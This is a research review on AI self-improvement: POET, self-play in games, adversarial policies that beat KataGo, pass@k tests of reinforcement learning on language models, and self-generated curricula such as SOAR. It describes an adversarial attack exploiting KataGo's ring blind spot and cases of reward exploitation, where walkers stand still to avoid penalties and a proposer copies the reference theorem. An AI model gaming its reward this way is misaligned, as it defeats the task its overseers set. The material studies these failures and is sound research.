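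Wang and colleagues tested whether training on other courses first mattered by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. They used the same network design and training method, with five runs per course and up to 16,000 training steps per run. A course counts as solved at a score of 230. The best scores from direct training were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers stopped at the first serious obstacle and stood still, because a fall lost them 100 points.

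This control tests whether POET finds solutions that direct training can't, not just whether it finds them faster. The direct runs had settled into a behavior that small changes could only make worse, so more training of the same kind was unlikely to help. If POET were only faster, those runs would have been making slow progress toward the same result. The network was capable of crossing these courses, since POET found weights that did so, but direct training did not find such weights in five runs per course.

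The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved, so the test could not reveal courses where direct training would have done better. POET also used far more total computation. One of its larger runs trained walkers on up to 20 courses at a time for up to 25,200 rounds, or about 500,000 training steps. The researchers addressed this in part with a second control, in which a walker practiced on a fixed sequence of gradually harder courses. They gave it as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its direct ancestors, but did not count POET's other branches. This control often solved the easier targets but fell well short on the harder ones.

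A third control better addresses the objection about computation. Wang and colleagues ran the system three more times with transfers between courses switched off. These runs solved no courses in the hardest category, whereas all three full runs had solved courses in that category. Together, the controls are good evidence that indirect routes can lead to skills that direct training misses, as the arithmetic of stepping stones would suggest.

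However, each POET walker is a specialist, and POET could only generate courses from a short list of obstacle types with fixed maximum sizes. The follow-up *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original demonstration still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

### What games supply

These successes depended on conditions that are rare elsewhere. The rules of Go are exact, so the search can look many moves ahead without error. The rules also determine the winner of every game, so the verifier is never wrong. Simulation is fast enough that AlphaGo Zero played more than eight games a second for 40 days. A chemistry laboratory cannot run experiments at that rate, and few real tasks have such a reliable verifier. Formal theorem proving is perhaps the closest match, because a proof checker applies exact rules and determines whether each proof is valid.

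Self-play can work in games where players cannot see everything. In Stratego, where players hide their pieces from each other, a program called DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the Gravon platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned an online strategy game with only wins and losses as its reward. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings.

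A learner can beat its previous version every time without making progress. Suppose it plays rock, paper, scissors against its latest copy. If that copy always plays rock, the learner switches to paper. The next copy always plays paper, so the learner switches to scissors, and then back to rock to beat the copy that plays scissors.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. To guard against such cycles, its main agents trained against a mix of current and past agents, including some trained only to exploit weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it is weaker evidence about learning from scratch.

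### Amateurs' tricks that beat superhuman programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that these cycles persist at the highest level of Go. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through a loop like AlphaZero's. The adversary therefore learned to beat that one opponent without becoming a good player in general.

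The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Its main strategy gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger KataGo doesn't detect until too late. Most amateurs can beat the adversary, even though KataGo can beat any of those amateurs. Human experts have also learned the strategy and used it to win.

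KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained the adversary further, and it won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move. Increasing KataGo's search to 65,536 simulations helped, but the adversary still won 27% of games, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

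Tseng and colleagues also had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself is the cause, since games against an opponent with the same blind spots are unlikely to expose them. They reached this explanation by elimination and have not tested it directly.

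The gains in ordinary play remain despite these defeats. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a large advantage. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), reported that Shin received a two-stone handicap and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. A program with a high rating beats the usual range of opponents, but it can still have weaknesses that games against copies of itself never expose.

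### From game trees to text

Several groups have applied the AlphaGo Zero loop to language models. The model writes many branching lines of reasoning, a verifier or a learned scorer picks the good ones, and the model trains on them. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives rStar-Math and AlphaLLM as examples in which the model and its scorer improve alternately.

The loop only works if search reliably improves on the model's first choice, and in text it often does not. AlphaZero kept getting stronger with more search time, but when *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style search on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle, accuracy fell once the number of simulations passed a moderate level. One plausible reason is that a longer search has more chances to find a bad answer that the scorer overrates. With a modified search that narrows the candidates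 in rounds, accuracy did rise with more computation.

Visit counts are also a problem when tree search is applied to text, because two branches may express the same idea in different words, whereas two branches in Go are different moves. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that ordinary tree search therefore wastes effort on repeats, and reports better results when a learned measure groups similar branches. It also cites evidence that training with tree search can bring only modest gains over simpler methods such as GRPO.

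In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) left the searching to game programs. They trained a separate self-play expert for each of four small board games, including Connect4 and a simplified Othello. They then converted the experts' searches into about 15,600 written examples that compare possible moves and their consequences. In the most successful version, the language model wrote its own answers while a frozen copy with access to the search record guided each next word.

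A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its win rate on 15 unfamiliar games from 15% to 45%. Its average score on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 24.1 to 36.6, though the training contained no mathematics. Most of the mathematics gain did not come from search. When simple programs that follow fixed rules replaced the experts, the score still reached 33.9, which is nearly four-fifths of the gain.

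The improvement also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B went from 74.9 to 75.0 in mathematics when it could reason at length before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. Qwen3-4B-Base had not had the usual training to follow instructions, so part of its gain may come from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the required form. The mathematics scores are single-attempt averages, so they don't show whether a model became able to solve new problems or just more reliable on those it could already solve.

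## Trained models compared with repeated sampling from the original model

Researchers usually distinguish new ability from better reliability by sampling many answers to each problem from both the original and trained models. They might draw 256 answers per problem from each model, then plot pass@k for k from 1 to 256. The trained model nearly always leads at k = 1. If training has added new abilities, it should still lead at k = 256.

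### Reading the curves

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them every time and the other 40 never. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 60%. But the base model can be expected to solve more than 60% of the problems after about nine attempts at each, and 99.9% after 64, while the trained model stays at 60% with any number of attempts.

Curves that meet at large k suggest sharpening, because the base model could already solve the same share of problems with more attempts. If they cross, that suggests training has also made some problems harder to solve. If the trained model stays ahead up to the largest k tested, it solves a larger share of problems at that budget, though a larger budget might close the gap. Because the curves are averages, a trained model can fall behind overall and still solve a few problems that the base model missed.

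### Yue and colleagues' experiments

Most later papers respond to Yue and colleagues' version of this test. Yue and colleagues took open models that other groups had trained on checked answers and compared each with the model it started from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a demanding American high-school competition. Other comparisons used programming problems and mathematics questions about images. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets.

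The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1 but lower once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Trained models known for high AIME scores started up to 30 points ahead but also fell behind as k increased. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

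Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

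| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and barely reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by another 3.2 points but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 4.4 points.

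The evidence that training adds little to the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it always narrows that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three scored slightly above the base model and three slightly below at 256 attempts per problem (k = 256), with scores from 67.0% to 69.7%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly above the base model.

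The test can detect when training enables a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of samples per problem (k). Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, provides solutions that did not come from the base model.

### Whether the base model already contained the solutions

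Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also measured how expected the trained model's answers were to the base model. For an answer of T tokens, which are words or parts of words, they calculated

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token)),

where P is the probability that the base model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the base model would have written exactly this answer with certainty, and higher values mean that the text is less expected. The researchers drew 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from both models. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they looked like text that the base model tends to produce.

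Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity can be low even when the base model is very unlikely to produce the step that matters. For example, a 1,000-token answer might depend on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one would make the whole answer a million times more likely but lower its perplexity by only 1.4%.

Training seems to act on a small number of tokens. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) compared Qwen3-14B's probabilities on 2,048 tokens of mathematical text before and after training. Five percent of the tokens accounted for half of the total change. Most of the change occurred where the base model had been uncertain, which fits sharpening. But perplexity is averaged over a whole answer, which would dilute these changes, so low perplexity is weak evidence that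 the base model could readily have found the solution.

### Longer and larger runs

Verma also ran the pass@k test on the same pair of models after 200 training steps. On 30 mathematics problems, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 problems solved to 19. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem solves it within 64 attempts only 47% of the time, so chance on a single problem could have reversed the result. However, the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model missed. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this test, but cautions that the test does not cover ProRL, a different training recipe.

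In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for many more steps on a broad mix of tasks and from time to time reset the reference model, the fixed copy that limits how far training can drift. They argue that earlier studies stopped before new abilities had time to develop. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's evidence that training extended the model's abilities comes from two-dimensional letter puzzles on which the base model did badly. The broad mix of tasks makes it hard to tell which part of the training produced the gain.

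Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, give a theoretical reason why reach might shrink at first and grow later. Consider one point in a solution where the model chooses among several tokens. On average, a training step changes the score behind token v by

Δz(v) = η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u)],

where the sum runs over all the other tokens u, η is the step size, π is the model's probability for a token and A is its advantage. If the advantages average to zero, as they do when training subtracts the mean reward, this reduces to η · π(v) · A(v). A token that the model rarely picks therefore barely moves, however good it is.

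Suppose token X leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, Y 10% of the time and Z always. The model picks X and Y about equally often and Z once in 1,000 times. The push on X is then about 190 times the push on Z, so training makes X more likely until Y is rarely picked. Once X's probability reaches 99.8%, the average reward is almost the same as X's own reward, so X gets almost no further push. If Z's probability is still 0.1%, the push on Z is now about four times the push on X.

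More training can restore reach only if Z remains probable enough after the first stage for the model to sample it. Yao and colleagues therefore propose using only the part of the update that makes below-average answers less likely, and report that this preserves much of the variety of the base model's answers.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite sequence for a much larger run in *Ring-Zero*. They trained a trillion-parameter model directly from its base version, without human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off. They call the early phase "discovery" and the longer phase after it "sharpening".

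The early rise is a gain in reach by the usual measure, but longer answers may explain part of it. The base model seldom worked through problems step by step, and the researchers gradually raised the limit on answer length during training. Longer attempts use more computation, so models compared at the same k may use very different amounts. Tang and colleagues describe this phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which suggests that the base model already had these abilities in some form.

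### When reward stays near zero and then jumps

If a benchmark uses existing problems, the base model may have already seen them. Sun and colleagues made this less likely by writing new problems in a new programming language. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue, and reject all others.

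With the rules of the language in its prompt, the base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate on the set below about one in 4,000, at 95% confidence, which is a much tighter bound than 128 failures on one problem can give.

Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. The researchers continued training that model with the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model solved the whole test set.

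It is hard to call this sharpening in any practical sense, because the base model's successes, if it had any, were too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Partial credit provided the missing intermediate steps, since two failed programs could now earn different rewards.

The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit also stalled and complete solutions never appeared. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they resembled the target. Practice on puzzles about matching repeated color patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target, while practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the colors as binary digits did not.

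Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine features that it had practiced only separately, such as a moving container and gravity, and succeeded 60–70% of the time on several such combinations. Its success rate stayed near zero on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly.

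### New combinations of old skills

Several studies suggest that training can produce new combinations of skills when a model already has the individual skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of people and wrote their biographies. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned some of the facts during training and read others in the prompt. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model has to find the editor's name in the prompt and remember who the partner is.

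Researchers taught a model to answer from memory and from the prompt separately, then used reinforcement learning on questions that needed both skills. With k = 512 samples per question, the model still clearly outperformed its version from before reinforcement learning. They trained a second model on worked answers to the combined questions, then applied the same reinforcement learning. For this model, the curves before and after reinforcement learning met by k = 32. Models that had learned only one of the two skills generalized poorly after reinforcement learning.

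These comparisons start from a model that had already learned the separate skills, so they isolate what the reinforcement learning added. They don't test whether reinforcement learning could have taught those skills.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small models on artificial tasks. Some versions performed every component reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of practice on worked examples of combining the components, they solved some tasks, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result, because their model already answered 24% of the hardest combined questions before reinforcement learning and so had plenty of successes to learn from.

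Qu proposes measuring before training whether the model can perform the components of a problem and whether it ever produces a whole solution. If it does both, reinforcement learning should mainly make it more reliable. If it can perform the components but almost never combines them, it may need easier combinations or partial rewards first. If it lacks the components, it needs to learn them from other data. If it solves the whole problem but fails on the supposed components, it may have memorized the answer or found another route.

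Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked for new combinations in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses given numbers to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target. With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers. The trained models solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

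In another run, the researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or extended it, but the model still learned to use that form. The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely matched them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. The trained model's ability to recognize when the form was useful was therefore largely new.

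Some forms remained hard, such as A/(B − C/D), where a model has to commit to a division before it has computed the divisor. The smallest trained model was right 61% of the time when it used four-number divisions with the complicated part last, compared with 88% when the two sides were balanced.

### Changing what the model practices on

If a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, a few worked examples near the edge of its ability might help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a training procedure around this idea. Each round has three steps:

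1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which sorts the problems by how many attempts they need.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student solves only rarely or not at all, and the student trains on them.
3. The student practices with ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include both successes and difficult cases.

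After three rounds with the curriculum, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its results varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B gained between 5 and 24 points on each benchmark, while Llama-3.1-8B lost between 10 and 18. On two of the three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary training than with the curriculum.

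The 9.8-point gain warrants caution because two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The base models also scored surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 23% within 256 attempts, whereas the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B averages 46% on single attempts at AIME problems in Verma's tests. If the prompts or length limits lowered the base models' scores, part of the gain may come from learning to handle them.

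The paper also reports that models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of 538 problems that the base models had failed. Some of these counts conflict with the paper's percentages. For one model, the count is 86 unsolved problems, but the percentages imply 53. Cai and colleagues do not report how many of the 538 the base models would have solved with another 256 attempts.

Even if the whole gain is real, the teacher's solutions contributed information from outside. Verified practice alone did not produce it.

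*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested SvS, a self-play method with no separate teacher. The model reads one of its own correct solutions to a hard problem and writes a new problem that should have the same answer, so the known answer can be used to check attempts at the new problem. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, SvS raised Pass@32 by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 points on AIME 2025, or roughly five to seven problems out of 30.

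The difference is large, but the comparison is with another trained model. Standard training often lowers pass@k at large k, so part of SvS's advantage may come from keeping variety that the base model already had. Also, 32 attempts is fewer than the number at which many of the curves in Yue and colleagues' tests crossed.

### Objections to the test

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a correct answer among many samples may still be weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

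Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by guessing. They removed AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the curves kept a similar shape. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

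Such judgments can be lenient. In one of the two AIME solutions printed in the paper as examples of correct reasoning, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it arrives at the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the answer was more than a guess, but a strict marker would have rejected the solution. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, which are checked with test suites.

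Contamination, where the original training data included test problems or their solutions, could also favor the base model. If the model recalls a published solution once in 200 attempts, that recall will look like reasoning ability at k = 1,024. AIME 2024 took place months before the Qwen2.5 models came out. The programming problems in Yue and colleagues' main test date from August 2024 to January 2025, which makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tasks built on invented puzzles or people avoid most of the problem, and the studies that used them found the clearest gains in reach. But these tasks are narrower, so they don't show how often such gains occur in ordinary mathematics.

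Another objection is that nobody asks a model the same question 1,000 times in practice. For a user who needs one answer and has no way to check it, pass@1 matters far more. Yue and colleagues accept this and use large k only to explore what a model can do. With a proof checker or a good test suite, though, taking hundreds of attempts is practical, and the computation required can be compared with that of training. The 450 training steps in their study produced about 460,000 answers. The same number would have given each of the 821 test problems about 560 attempts. For those problems alone, sampling from the base model would have been the better use of the computation, provided something could check the answers. For a model that will answer millions of other questions, training takes much less computation than sampling hundreds of answers to each one.

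A lower pass@k may reflect repetition rather than lost ability. A trained model that writes nearly the same solution 256 times gets little benefit from the extra attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Repetition therefore explains part of the loss in their tests, though random variation in wording helps less than trying different methods. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also raised pass@k at large k but didn't close the gap.

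### Which findings conflict

Yue and colleagues' results and the Manufactoria experiment agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, pass/fail reward alone did not let the model solve problems beyond its starting ability, and the Manufactoria model improved only after partial credit or related practice. The distilled model and Cai and colleagues' curriculum also had outside help, so their gains are consistent with a limit on what a model learns from its own attempts. ProRL used longer training and more varied tasks than Yue and colleagues, who left open whether larger training runs could overtake the base model.

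Accounts conflict on when reach grows or shrinks during training. Yao and colleagues expect it to shrink early and recover later, but in the trillion-parameter run it grew early and then stopped growing. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step run, it barely changed at first and then shrank. Model size, answer length and starting model differ among these cases, so they don't establish which order is typical.

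The opposite results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are harder to attribute to differences in method, because Cai and colleagues trained both with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems from the same source. The starting model evidently matters a great deal, so a crossing found in one family of models is weak evidence about another, especially when an unsuitable prompt or length limit may have affected the base model's score.

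## Experiments on problems the model almost never solves

Easier exercises can help a model learn to solve problems it almost always fails, but people or a stronger model usually have to supply them. Sundaram and colleagues tested whether a model can write useful exercises for itself. A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still know enough to write simple exercises on the chain rule, and practicing those might help it solve the harder problem.

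### Two nested loops

The SOAR method starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One copy, the proposer (the paper's "teacher"), writes mathematics questions with answers. The other, the solver (the "student"), trains on them to get better at competition problems that the model had failed 128 times each. The proposer never sees these problems. Its prompt is the same every time and asks for an original question on a topic such as algebra or geometry, so its reward is its only information about the hard problems.

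Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, which the program divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten steps, making 16 short training runs.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard problems, and so does the solver as it was before training.
4. The proposer earns a reward for each set, and a training step makes questions like those in the better sets more likely.

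The solver's training forms the inner loop and the proposer's training the outer loop. The reward for a set X is

R(X) = accuracy on the hard problems after training on X − accuracy before,

averaged over the four copies. Suppose the solver gets one of the 64 problems right at first, and its trained copies get 1, 2, 2 and 3 right. Their average is 2, so the set earns 1/64, or about 0.016, and every question in the set receives that reward.

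SOAR then discards the trained copies, leaving the solver unchanged. But when the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a gain of about two-thirds of a problem in 64, SOAR promotes a copy trained on the best set to be the new solver. Rewards fall after a promotion because the proposer has to find questions that help a better solver. In one run shown in the paper, promotions came after about 27 and 86 rounds. SOAR saves the questions that led to each promotion.

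### Results on held-out problems

The researchers collected 719 hard problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, three sets of competition mathematics problems. They used half of each collection for training and kept the other half for the final test. They took the MATH problems from the benchmark's official test set because the model scored 60% on the training problems and only 37% on the test problems, which suggests that it had already seen some of the training problems.

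The researchers ran SOAR four times on MATH and four times on HARP, for up to 200 rounds each. They then trained fresh copies of the base model on the promotion questions together with the hard training problems, and gave each copy 32 attempts at every held-out problem. Most of the figures below are averages over 6 to 12 of these training runs.

| Training | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
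|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, with four times the attempts | 12.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Hard problems and questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's promotion questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% or 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
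| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training questions | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

The promotion questions added 9.3 points on MATH, or about 33 of the 360 test problems, and 4.2 points on HARP, compared with training on the hard problems alone. Making four times as many attempts per problem during direct training added only 2.8 points on MATH. SOAR's questions, at most 256 per run, recovered 75% of the gain on MATH that came from using the full MATH training set of human-written exercises, and about half of that gain on HARP.

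SOAR never trained on OlympiadBench, but its questions also improved results on that benchmark. Questions developed on HARP added 5.1 points and questions developed on MATH added 3.7, or about eight and six problems out of 158. The paper's text gives gains of 3 and 6 points, which do not match its results table. The standard deviation across runs was about 3 points for each, so these gains are less certain than the one on MATH.

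The promotion questions came only from runs that had reached several promotions, which could have favored lucky runs. This selection is unlikely to explain the result, because when the researchers drew new questions from the final proposers of all four runs, pass@32 was 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, close to the results with promotion questions.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 32.8% of the promotion questions to have correct answers. About a third were not well posed. In one, the task is to find x given "x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y²", and the listed answer is 3, although the equation has two unknowns.

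Questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty had correct answers 55.5% of the time but helped less. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to a lack of variety. On a measure that roughly counts the distinct ideas in 128 questions, these questions scored 10.8, the promotion questions 28.3, and the untrained proposer's questions 34.9.

A wrong reference answer may also do limited damage, because if none of the solver's attempts match it, they all count as wrong and the question wastes computation without reinforcing a mistake. The solver earned up to a sixth of the full reward just for presenting an answer in the required form. But direct training on the hard problems included the same partial reward, so learning the format is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods.

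### Rare successes and the limits of the claim

Sundaram and colleagues conclude that SOAR lets a model learn from problems on which direct training stalls. The results support this, but the model could already occasionally solve some of these problems. The base model solved some on a second test, and direct training raised its pass@32 on MATH to 9.6%.

The base model's score was also still rising quickly with more attempts, from 3.9% at 16 to 7.5% at 32. If the curve keeps its shape, the base model would need roughly 100 attempts to reach the 18.9% that a solver trained on SOAR's questions reaches in 32. This is a real gain at a fixed number of attempts, but the paper doesn't report whether it would persist with hundreds of attempts. Even after training on the promotion questions, the solver succeeded in only 1.7% of single attempts on MATH.

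The proposer did not become better at solving the hard problems either, and did no better than the base model when the researchers gave it the test problems directly. Sundaram and colleagues take this as evidence that writing useful exercises and solving hard problems are separate abilities. They describe the proposer's improvement as sharpening, meaning that training made it more reliable at writing useful exercises, which it could already do. Questions from the untrained proposer sometimes helped a solver as much as those from the trained one, but the results varied more from run to run.

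The larger direct run, with four times the attempts, did not match SOAR's total compute. It used at most about 1.5 million attempts, whereas SOAR's inner loops alone involve about 8.2 million solver attempts over 200 rounds. Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours. More direct training might not have helped, because test scores fell late in the direct runs. However, *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many training steps and then abruptly become solvable, so a flat stretch alone does not show that learning has ended.

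SOAR's improvement also came in only a few steps. The sets of 128, 192 or 256 promotion questions correspond to two, three or four promotions. In a slightly different version, where the proposer wrote the question first and the answer in a separate step, no run got past one promotion, and the resulting questions gave little or no improvement over direct training. The experiments used a single 3-billion-parameter model, so they cannot show how far a larger model could continue improving.

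### Rewarding progress or difficulty

Many self-play systems reward the proposer for questions that the solver finds difficult but not impossible. In Sundaram and colleagues' version, the proposer earns 1 − s for a question that the solver answers correctly a fraction s of the time, or nothing if s is zero. This takes much less computation than measuring progress, since the system only has to count correct answers. But as Chen, Lu and colleagues point out in *INFUSER* (2026), a question may be hard because it is ambiguous or has the wrong reference answer.

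Sundaram and colleagues trained three proposers with the difficulty reward. One produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three benchmarks, while at least one of the others was highly effective. Rewarding measured progress gave much more consistent results across four runs on each benchmark. But with only three difficulty-rewarded proposers, a single failure strongly affects the average, and the sample is too small to reliably estimate how often such failures occur.

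Two newer methods estimate progress without training 16 solvers in each round. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for questions that would change the solver's weights in a direction that also helps on a small set of reference problems. If g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a generated question and h is the gradient on the reference problems, a small training step of size η on the question reduces the reference loss by about η⟨g, h⟩. The reward is the cosine of the angle between g and h, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Using the cosine prevents a question from scoring well just because its gradient is large.

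The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which practiced on programming tasks, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference. They ran the difficulty reward and the gradient reward three times each, and the version with no proposer training once.

| Training | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver, with proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
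| Solver, with proposer rewarded by gradient | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came without training the proposer to write better questions. The gradient reward added 1.5 points on coding and about 2.7 on mathematics over the difficulty reward, but it took more compute. At 40 GPU-hours it trailed the difficulty reward on both, and at 69 GPU-hours it led by no more than one point. The mathematics problems in the reference set may also have given it an advantage on the mathematics tests.

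A proposer can exploit this reward too. In a theorem-proving version, the proposer received the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and after 75 rounds 96% of its eligible questions were close copies of that theorem. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty nearly eliminated the copying. With this change, the method proved 2,031 theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computation, but the researchers ran each version only once.

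INFUSER uses a similar reward with questions drawn from textbooks. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base against a reference set of 800 science questions and raised its average on four general reasoning tests from 34.4% to 40.6%. Four other self-improvement methods scored between 37.1% and 38.9%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding progress, because the methods also differ in other ways; some did not use textbooks, for example. Average accuracy also can't show whether INFUSER solved problems that the base model almost never solved.

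### Guiding self-play toward hard programming problems

In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) instead showed the proposer the hard problems. They started with 601 programming problems and kept 146 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, three ordinary reinforcement-learning runs and an existing self-play model had all failed to solve in 100 attempts each. They then did a further training run on the remaining problems and removed any that it could solve. The proposer used the surviving problems, which the paper calls goalposts, to guide new practice questions.

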